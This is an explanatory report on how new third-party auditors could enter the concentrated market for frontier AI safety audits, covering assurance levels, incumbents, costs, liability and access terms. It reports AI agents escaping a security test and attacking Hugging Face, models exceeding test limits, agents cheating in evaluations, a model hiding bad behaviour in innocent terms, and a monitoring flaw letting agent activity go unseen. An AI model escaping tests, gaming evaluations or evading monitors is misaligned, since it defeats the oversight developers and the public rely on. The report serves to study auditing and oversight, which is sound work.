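# Market entry for third-party AI safety auditors in concentrated markets

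## What is frontier AI auditing, and who does it now?

Frontier AI auditing is the outside examination of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and usually publish a summary, called a system card, when they release a new model. Outsiders can confirm little of it because most of the underlying evidence is confidential. An auditor sees part of that evidence and tells customers, governments or the public what it found. Accountants have long done something similar with company finances, but AI auditing is new and few organisations do it. Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet settles what a rigorous audit involves.

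### Evaluation, audit and embedded assessment

An evaluation measures some property of a model. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate how long a task the model could complete on its own. METR (2026) had access to two versions of the model and to its raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning text it produces before answering. Such a measurement does not by itself show whether the developer has done enough about the risk.

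An evaluator becomes an auditor when it assesses evidence against a claim or a standard and reaches a conclusion. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's own models might sabotage the company's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts that review among the first frontier AI audits, though of the least demanding grade in its scheme.

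In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer for a period, ideally with access close to that of its staff. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to examine the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games its task instead of doing it). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. An embedded assessment can also be an audit. Apollo Research, which is to work at OpenAI on similar terms, will assess four stated claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, according to the announcement quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

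Much of the work that developers pay outsiders to do is not auditing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes third-party assessment from auditing and sorts it by purpose. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own tests by re-running them or reviewing the reasoning. In robustness work, the assessor uses its own methods. In supplementation, the assessor provides extra expertise, or extra staff at busy times. A firm can make its living from supplementation and learn a lot about frontier models without ever auditing one.

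### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to information that the public cannot see. The audit covers the whole company because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still be wrong about the company. The developer may run a riskier version internally, loosen a filter the week after the test, or protect its public product well but store its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) insecurely. The paper calls such mistaken conclusions about the company "abstraction errors".

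An audit can rule out more of these errors when the auditor has more time and access, so the paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In the table, "black-box" access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, "gray-box" access adds a partial view of the internals, and "white-box" access gives a full view. The costs are the paper's own estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

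| Level | Length | Typical access | What an audit can still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; safety documentation; decision records; interviews across several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
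| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

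Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommend that level as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They list early AAL-1 audits, but they also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist". Both statements can hold because the requirements for AAL-1 are loose. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call the result an audit.

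Their date for AAL-2 has passed. The embedded assessments at OpenAI go beyond AAL-1 in some respects, since the assessors work on site and see internal test data, but Transluce's six weeks fall short of the months that AAL-2 requires. AAL-2 also calls for interviews with a developer's safety, security, policy and product staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all. Practice in late 2026 therefore seems to be between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

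### Why demand rose in 2026

Demand for this work jumped in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a security test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts how two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another nonprofit, investigated on site over six days. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had also exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers, and the same month OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord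 that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that the accord's steps are voluntary. OpenAI cited the accord when it named its embedded assessors in November, but several safety researchers, and one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. The new demand therefore depends mostly on pledges that the developers buying the audits can narrow.

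### The organisations now at work

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These four and Anthropic's partner Accenture account for most of the embedded work announced so far. A wider group tests models from outside the companies.

- METR, a nonprofit in California, measures what models can do without human help and reviews developers' own risk assessments. At OpenAI it will assess alignment (whether models follow their developers' intentions) and monitoring.
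- Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Its legal form is harder to pin down: ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls it a company, but applies the word to METR and Transluce as well.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, studies model behaviour and builds open tools for analysing what AI agents do.
- Goodfire, a company, specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It will analyse OpenAI's models during training, chiefly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role closer to supplementation than to audit.
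- Redwood Research, a nonprofit, studies the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Greenblatt, of the Hugging Face investigation, works there.
- Accenture, a large consulting company, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from the inside through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.
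- Vals AI, a company, runs benchmarks of models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work.
- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are public bodies that test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed.

Narrower specialists work alongside them, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, and Irregular, which tests their hacking ability. Ordinary contractors have an interest too, and Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Most of the organisations listed here evaluate models, but far fewer have ever issued a conclusion on a developer's claims.

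### Few buyers, few sellers

The market has few buyers and few sellers. Brundage and colleagues found that developers took part in assessments voluntarily and that a few developers accounted for most of them. For example, the model evaluations linked from METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* include five partnerships with developers between April 2025 and September 2026, four with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. As for sellers, Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on AI verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The Frontier Model Forum says that even fewer can do rigorous and secure work on frontier models.

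A new auditor that two or three developers turn down has almost no other potential clients. A young accounting firm can start with small clients and work up, but frontier AI has hardly any small clients. Developers can also set the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says they "have all the bargaining power". Outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, which is harder for a newcomer because it may have to build tests that an established evaluator already has. Even a completed job may do little for a newcomer's reputation, because some system cards do not name the evaluators behind the results. Brundage and colleagues point out that other developers then cannot seek those evaluators out.

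The small number of sellers also makes it harder for new auditors to enter the market. Developers have already vetted the incumbents and know how they work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "sustained relationships built on trusted access", which makes sense for OpenAI but disadvantages firms that don't yet have a relationship with it. Incumbents also employ many of the few people with the right skills, and they write the field's early norms. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations from an industry group whose chair works at Transluce. AEF-1 may well protect evaluators, including newcomers, from bad terms. But if buyers or governments later turn such a document into an entry requirement, incumbents will have a head start in meeting it.

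An incumbent's mistakes can also lead developers to demand more of every auditor. ITPro traced faulty test set-ups behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single supplier, Irregular. A cautious developer now has reason to question any outside tester more closely, and unknown testers will find those questions hardest to answer.

New auditors can still enter this market. In November 2026, OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its 2025 account of external testing had mentioned the first two but not the last two. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the Accenture deal is non-exclusive and that Anthropic has promised further evaluators. Some buyers and officials want new auditors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that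 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, and Curi found White House officials who think the existing groups are too close to the developers. The buyers might instead organise the testing themselves. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a joint standards body to test models before deployment. Such a body could give new auditors one point of entry instead of several, or it could shut them out altogether.

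### Registration, designation and accreditation

In most established assurance markets, someone other than the client has a say in who may audit. Suppose a ten-person security firm wants to audit how a developer protects its model weights. Under registration, the firm files a form disclosing details such as its owners, clients and sources of income, and an office adds it to an official list with little or no test of its competence. Under designation, a public authority decides that the firm is competent and independent enough for a stated kind of audit, perhaps information security but not biological risk. Under accreditation, a recognised body, often outside government, confirms that the firm's people and methods meet a published standard of competence. An authority may accept accreditation as evidence when it designates. US bills and laws use the term independent verification organization,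 or IVO, for an AI auditor that a government has designated or licensed.

Registration is cheap for the ten-person firm, but being listed will not convince a developer that the firm is any good. Accreditation could, though it would make starting up slower and more expensive. Brundage and colleagues favour accreditation, and propose a programme with tiered certificates, endorsements for particular specialties, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. They assume that auditors are accredited from AAL-2 upwards. The programme was still a proposal when they wrote, and in practice a firm could audit if a developer was willing to let it in. Their many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who signed as individuals but whose employers would be early candidates for accreditation.

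## What must a new firm have before it can audit a frontier developer?

Even after a developer agrees to give it access, a ten-person security firm needs skilled staff, a computing budget, secure systems, tested methods, a reputation, freedom from conflicts of interest, and liability cover. Existing auditors need all of this too, so these requirements keep newcomers out only when they are harder for newcomers to meet. That happens when incumbents met them earlier at lower cost, or when someone else paid the incumbents' costs. It also matters whether a firm could recover its spending if it left the market. Economists call spending that can't be recovered a sunk cost. With only two or three possible clients, a new firm runs a high risk of losing that money.

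| Requirement | Could a firm recover the money on leaving? | Did existing auditors face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | No, but the staff easily find other work | Yes, when salaries were lower |
| Computing | No, but the firm can stop buying at any time | Often not, thanks to free credits |
| Security | Little of it | Yes, though they could build it up gradually |
| Tested methods | Partly, by selling tests or software | Yes, often with donors' money |
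| Reputation | No | Yes, when they had fewer rivals |
| Freedom from conflicts | No, since the cost is income forgone | Yes, but largely on terms they set themselves |
| Liability cover | No | Under ordinary law; stricter rules are still proposals |

### Skilled staff

An auditor has to understand how developers train their models. In a fundraising note, Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of training. METR therefore has to compete with the developers on pay to hire people who might otherwise work for them. She called growing the team the central constraint on METR's work. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026).

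According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), developers hold most of the expertise in frontier AI safety, but independent verification does not lack technical talent. Both can be true if enough capable people exist and most of them work for the companies that need auditing. Independence rules then reduce the number of eligible people further. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people could lead a frontier AI audit: 140 work for three developers, 30 left one of the three in the past two years (ten from each), and 30 have no recent ties. If a rule excludes anyone who worked for any frontier developer in the past two years, all auditors must share 30 people. If it excludes only those who worked for the developer under audit, 50 are available for each job, plus any current employees of the other two developers who are willing to leave and join an auditor.

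Such rules would apply to some of the field's best-known people. Miles Brundage, first author of the paper on AI Assurance Levels, spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024. He then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, as The Decoder reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A two-year rule would have kept him from auditing OpenAI until October 2026.

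A new firm also has to guess which skills to hire. For *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, a broader field than frontier AI audit. The interviewees included auditors, model evaluators, members of standards bodies, and people who train or certify others. They agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of risk management, but disagreed on how much of each and how to apply it. They supported certifying professionals but could not agree on who should do it, and some warned that certificates might not improve the work. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they show that insiders have not settled what qualifies someone as an auditor.

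Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks. That would suit a small specialist, which could hire people certified in information security without also needing biologists. But a personal certificate would leave with the employee, so a young firm could quickly lose its qualifications to a better-paying rival. Training more people would help every auditor. In *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, Faveri and Auld (2023) reviewed audit regimes for biofuels, food safety and data privacy, and similarly concluded that governments should not take a supply of competent auditors for granted.

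METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes some ways around the shortage, such as hiring researchers out of leading PhD programmes and turning contractors into employees. It credits generous donors and strong interest from candidates, both of which an unknown firm will lack. If the firm fails, the money it spent on salaries is lost, but its founders still have skills that developers badly want, which makes entry somewhat less risky than it looks.

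### Computing

Auditors increasingly use AI to read the evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, three people had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of AI agents at work, and they used other AI agents for much of the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that this took about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a model through software. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR took no fee. According to California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigators used a model from the same family as those in the attack, so they also depended on OpenAI for their tools.

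The credits alone cost as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate a whole AAL-1 audit might. A new firm that charged $500,000 for similar work and bought its own credits would have $100,000 left for salaries and other expenses. Most audits would need less computing than this one, because few involve a thousand agents, but longer audits with more access to internal records could easily need more.

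Barnes wrote that several developers give METR free credits to use their models, even when it is not running a particular evaluation. In March 2026, an attacker stole one of METR's access keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. METR failed to spot the theft because it was accustomed to heavy usage and, since it was not paying, had no spending limit that would have raised an alarm. By comparison, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, needed a donor to fund a similar amount of computing. Its *Support Us* page lists a separate $600,000 grant for this in July 2026.

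If the developer gives a newcomer the same credits, the newcomer doesn't face this barrier for that job. Otherwise it needs working capital or a grant, which some proposals would offer newcomers. It can buy credits as it needs them, so it risks much less money upfront than it would by building its own data centre.

### Security

Auditors attract hackers because they hold developers' secrets and sometimes have access to unreleased models. METR sorts its data into four classes, from least to most sensitive: published results; unpublished work on public models; material from private models and models' hidden reasoning; and business secrets such as model architectures, training methods and release dates. It restricts the two most sensitive classes to staff who need them.

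METR's defences still had gaps. The key stolen in March came from a researcher's personal cloud server, where a faulty app had silently switched off its login check. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. At the time, a bug in a public website could have exposed unpublished data. Some of that data came from sensitive models, and METR had put it in the wrong database. METR found no evidence that the attackers had noticed the bug.

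METR already had a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of a company's security controls at a single date. After the attacks it hired a head of security, planned to add a full-time engineer, bought more help from an outside consultancy and separated its public websites from its internal systems. Two security specialists are a small share of a staff of nearly 50, but they would be a fifth of a ten-person firm. Much of the spending is also sunk, because a firm cannot resell its certificate or its security procedures.

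Developers trusted METR before these incidents, and OpenAI still chose it as an embedded assessor in November. A firm with no track record might not survive a similar disclosure. Working on the developer's premises could make entry easier, because the developer's secrets can stay on its own machines and the auditor has less to protect. The auditor still needs trustworthy staff and a secure place to write its report.

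### Tested methods

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It drew on four of METR's own benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), two from others and eight open-ended challenges. A newcomer would have to build or borrow comparable tests and learn to interpret the results. METR found that agents had cheated in some runs that looked successful, which an inexperienced tester could record as evidence of real ability.

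The software for running evaluations is becoming easier to get. METR has released Hawk, its platform for large evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Vals AI has also published some of its testing software. Test questions are harder to get. Vals AI's chief executive writes in *Series A* that the company scores models on private question sets, because a model that has already seen the questions gets a misleadingly good score (Krishnan 2026). New firms therefore cannot simply copy the incumbents' best tests. An auditor that fails also cannot easily recover what it spent on its own questions. Developers might pay well for them, but the questions are useless as a test once developers train on them.

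The incumbents' advantage in benchmarks does not last long. Krishnan says that models master old benchmarks within months, so every auditor has to keep building new ones. A specialist that invents a good test, for example of how well model weights are protected, could overtake a much bigger firm in that field.

### Reputation and funding

A new firm needs a reputation, because an audit is worth little if nobody trusts the auditor. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) explains that reputation is also supposed to keep auditors honest. An auditor with many clients would lose more by misleading the public about one of them than it could gain, because the others would stop trusting it. This theory fits frontier AI poorly, because a newcomer has few clients with whom to build a reputation, and keeping one large client may matter more to it. Langenbucher also notes that outsiders may not be able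 to tell when a gatekeeper has failed. A bad frontier audit could easily go unnoticed, because a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years. Reputation can therefore keep out a capable newcomer while doing little to keep an established firm honest.

It also attracts money. METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Commitments are promises that may cover several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the growth is still large. Epoch AI received $22.7 million of general support from one donor, Coefficient Giving, in October. The much newer AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, or roughly $930,000 each. That is a lot for an institute that has so far mainly done research and advocacy about auditing, and Brundage's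 standing in the field surely helped.

Companies can also raise money. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and in August announced a $40 million investment that valued it at $400 million. Krishnan says its revenue had reached eight times the total for 2025, but the underlying figure isn't given, so the business could still be small. Gray Swan, an AI security company that came out of Carnegie Mellon University, also raised $40 million. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* notes that 11 recent system cards name it as a security evaluator.

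Vals AI and Gray Swan both have business besides frontier AI audits. Companies use Vals AI's results to choose which model to buy, and Gray Swan helps companies deploy AI securely. A new firm could likewise earn revenue and a reputation in a bigger market before it tries to audit a frontier developer. Investors have backed that kind of business. Whether they would back a firm that only audits frontier developers depends on how many auditors such a small market can support.

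### Freedom from conflicts of interest

To stay independent, an auditor has to turn down money. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Barnes's note said METR was open to donations from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, but according to its donation page, METR no longer accepts gifts from anyone employed by a frontier AI company. AVERI does accept donations from such employees. So far, each organisation has set its own funding rules. A firm that enters after governments set them may face stricter rules, and without wealthy donors it will find it harder to refuse money.

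Past work for a client can also count against an auditor. According to *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), an auditor's independence depends partly on which services it has already sold to the company. This is a problem for small firms because the easiest way to learn how a developer works is to sell it extra testing, which may later disqualify them from auditing that developer. In a market with three clients, a firm disqualified from auditing one loses a third of its possible business.

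An auditor that turns down fees can still have conflicts of interest. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relations with developers. It said it had worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but the problem would be worse for a newcomer with one client and no other income. A commenter from Redwood Research, replying to *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, said that Redwood depends little on official ties with developers and could survive losing them. Redwood has other research to fall back on, which a firm set up only to audit would lack.

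### Liability

A developer could sue an auditor over a leak or a breach of its terms, and people harmed by a model could sue because the auditor had called it safe. Princeton CITP reported that Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI evaluation, has called for more legal protection for outside evaluators against claims by developers, citing software security as a partial precedent. Such protection would matter most to small firms that cannot afford a long lawsuit.

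For claims by the public, the main choice is between negligence and strict liability. An auditor pays under negligence only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays whenever its audit was wrong and harm followed, even if it was careful. Langenbucher explains the economic case for strict liability, which is that an auditor that bears the full cost of its mistakes has a strong incentive to prevent them. But that cost could keep small firms out of the market. Suppose, with invented figures, that each audit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a flaw that causes $10 billion of damage. The expected liability is $10 million per audit, which is 20 times a $500,000 fee and more than any small firm could charge.

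Strict liability also would not make a small firm as careful as the theory predicts. A firm that owns $1 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1,000 per audit. Lawmakers could require insurance, but the Fortune commentary points out that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Insurers need audits to price those risks, but auditors could not start work until they were insured. Large consulting firms could bear more of the uncertainty themselves, so strict liability would probably leave the market to them and to firms with no assets to lose.

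Langenbucher rejects extending strict liability from finance to AI. She argues that financial markets are bound by rules, while the rules for AI compliance are still changing, and that AI reviewers also have to translate between disciplines such as law and engineering. Without a settled standard for a rigorous audit, it is hard to say when an audit was wrong. She would rather regulate auditors in advance, through accreditation and independence requirements like those for the EU's notified bodies, which certify products. She also wants auditors to disclose their methods in aggregate and publish short certificates or scores for individual clients. A new firm would have to pay to meet these requirements too, but it could estimate that cost beforehand, unlike the cost of liability for a catastrophe.

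Supporters of strict liability argue that an auditor without liability has too little to lose. They point to the credit rating agencies, whose ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Several laws relied on those ratings, yet the agencies were lightly regulated, and concern for their reputation did not prevent the failures. The comparison is persuasive for frontier AI, where reputation is an even weaker check because there are so few clients.

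Some of these supporters would cap a gatekeeper's liability. In the invented example, a $5 million cap would cut the expected cost to $5,000 per audit, or 1% of the fee. A small firm could plausibly insure against that liability. But the auditor would bear only 0.05% of the harm, so the cap would need to be combined with other checks.

Liability can also fail because the auditor agreed to check too little. TÜV India audited the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. Faveri and Auld report that the question of liability never arose, because the code used for the audit did not cover the building's structure. An AI auditor could protect itself the same way by agreeing to check only a few narrow claims.

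For now, capped liability for negligence with compulsory insurance looks more workable for small auditors than strict liability, if insurers will sell the cover. It would still favour the incumbents somewhat, because courts often judge negligence against accepted practice, and most accepted practice in frontier AI auditing comes from the incumbents.

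## How does an auditor get access to a developer's systems?

Even with official approval, a firm that has met all these requirements can't audit a frontier developer until the developer gives it access. Under California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). But the law doesn't require any developer to use one, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A ten-person security firm could therefore be designated and never do an audit. Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit from 2028, which guarantees work for some auditors, but each developer will hire its own.

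The developer decides what the auditor can see, how long the access lasts, and what the auditor may publish. Those terms determine which claims the auditor can check.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access, from shallowest to deepest | Claims an auditor can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a released model can do and how it treats ordinary users | Unreleased models and everything inside the company |
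| Unreleased model | Whether a model has dangerous abilities before release, and whether its safeguards hold | How the developer trained the model and uses it internally |
| Model internals, including versions saved during training | Whether bad tendencies appeared in training and later dropped out of sight | Whether the company's monitoring would catch them |
| Training and monitoring records, and the live systems behind them | Whether safeguards work in practice | Practices that nobody recorded |
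| Staff interviews | Whether staff follow written policy, and whether other evidence is missing | Whatever staff don't know or are afraid to say |

An auditor can use a public interface without an invitation. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 without the companies' involvement, and a newcomer could build a track record the same way. But to test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR depended on OpenAI for access, including to a version without the usual safeguards. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve its report.

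*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of problems that such tests can miss. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which the model said it might be undergoing a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An auditor who sees only the finished model can't see that rise or look for its cause. Some bad behaviour may even become invisible by the end of training, because the model has learned to describe it in innocent terms.

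Other problems lie outside the model. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so monitoring mostly missed it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left subagents, the helpers that agents call on, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. METR could not have found either flaw through a public interface.

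Interviews help an auditor interpret the rest of the evidence. Engineers know things nobody has written down, and an auditor can compare their accounts with the documents. Charnock and colleagues think most embedded assessments need evidence from systems, documents and staff.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors itself. In September it had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Under one principle, OpenAI gets time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. ITPro's report on the November agreements mentions no open call for applicants and no selection criteria. METR and Apollo Research had both worked with OpenAI before. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire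 declined.

OpenAI promised the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each agreement limits this access to a particular task.

Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms of access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' controls, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use, and examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI will give them selected models, versions saved during training, relevant training data and records of flagged behaviour. It can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or for security or intellectual property reasons, Mother Jones reports, and it chooses which staff they may interview.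 If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are better for an auditor than METR's in June, when the whole text needed OpenAI's approval.

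Evidence from staff is harder to publish. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo may report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers probably wouldn't learn what the employee said.

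The other three agreements are narrower or vaguer. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. A second METR assessment, on monitoring, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI expect to follow their six-week pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it also plans to publish some findings.

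Thezvi thinks an evaluator's primary function is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and none of the four tasks covers this. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, which helps, though OpenAI still decides whether to allow those conversations.

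### The dispute over three dismissals

In October 2026, a month before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

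All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. Balesni also described watching auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Sam Altman had publicly promised employee-like access.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. A rule about sensitive information may well cover the conversations an auditor most needs. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now be more cautious with outsiders. An established auditor may already have contacts who trust it, but a new one would have to win the trust of these more cautious employees.

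### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, Accenture, whose Faculty staff will test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly because of its "importance and urgency". CNBC mentions no open call and no terms for what Accenture may publish. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It was also discussing pilots of "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

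Dario Amodei's September proposal was more specific. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact material that was legally privileged, confidential to a third party, or sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. These terms are broader than any OpenAI has agreed to. It is unclear whether Accenture's contract matches them.

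Neither arrangement offers a small new firm a way to get access other than trying to attract an invitation. OpenAI mostly picked research groups that were already well known in the field, and Anthropic picked a company able to plan a billion-dollar investment alongside its own.

### What auditors need

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, such as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer should grant any request for relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluator. Under the OpenAI agreements, the assessor receives what is on an agreed list and negotiates for anything more.

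They also want assessments to be continuous, because developers change their models and safeguards so often that findings quickly go out of date. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control over them. They would take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board if the response was inadequate.

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure. OpenAI had planned for two days on site and agreed to further visits after early drafts of the report exposed gaps. The investigators also had to ask for a more complete set of transcripts. They got the extra visits and the transcripts only because OpenAI agreed.

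Short notice is one problem with ordinary model tests. Another is that developers limit information about how they built their models, according to 2025 work by Stosz and colleagues, cited by Kalkar and colleagues. Stosz and colleagues also say that evaluators need, among other things, access to intermediate states of a system.

Continuous access would produce better audits, but it could make entry harder. A team that has spent two years inside a developer knows its systems, and the developer would need months to onboard a replacement. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators so that they don't become too close to the developers they evaluate, though they admit that this requires enough qualified people. Rotation between organisations would also give newcomers regular chances to enter the market.

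### Developers' objections

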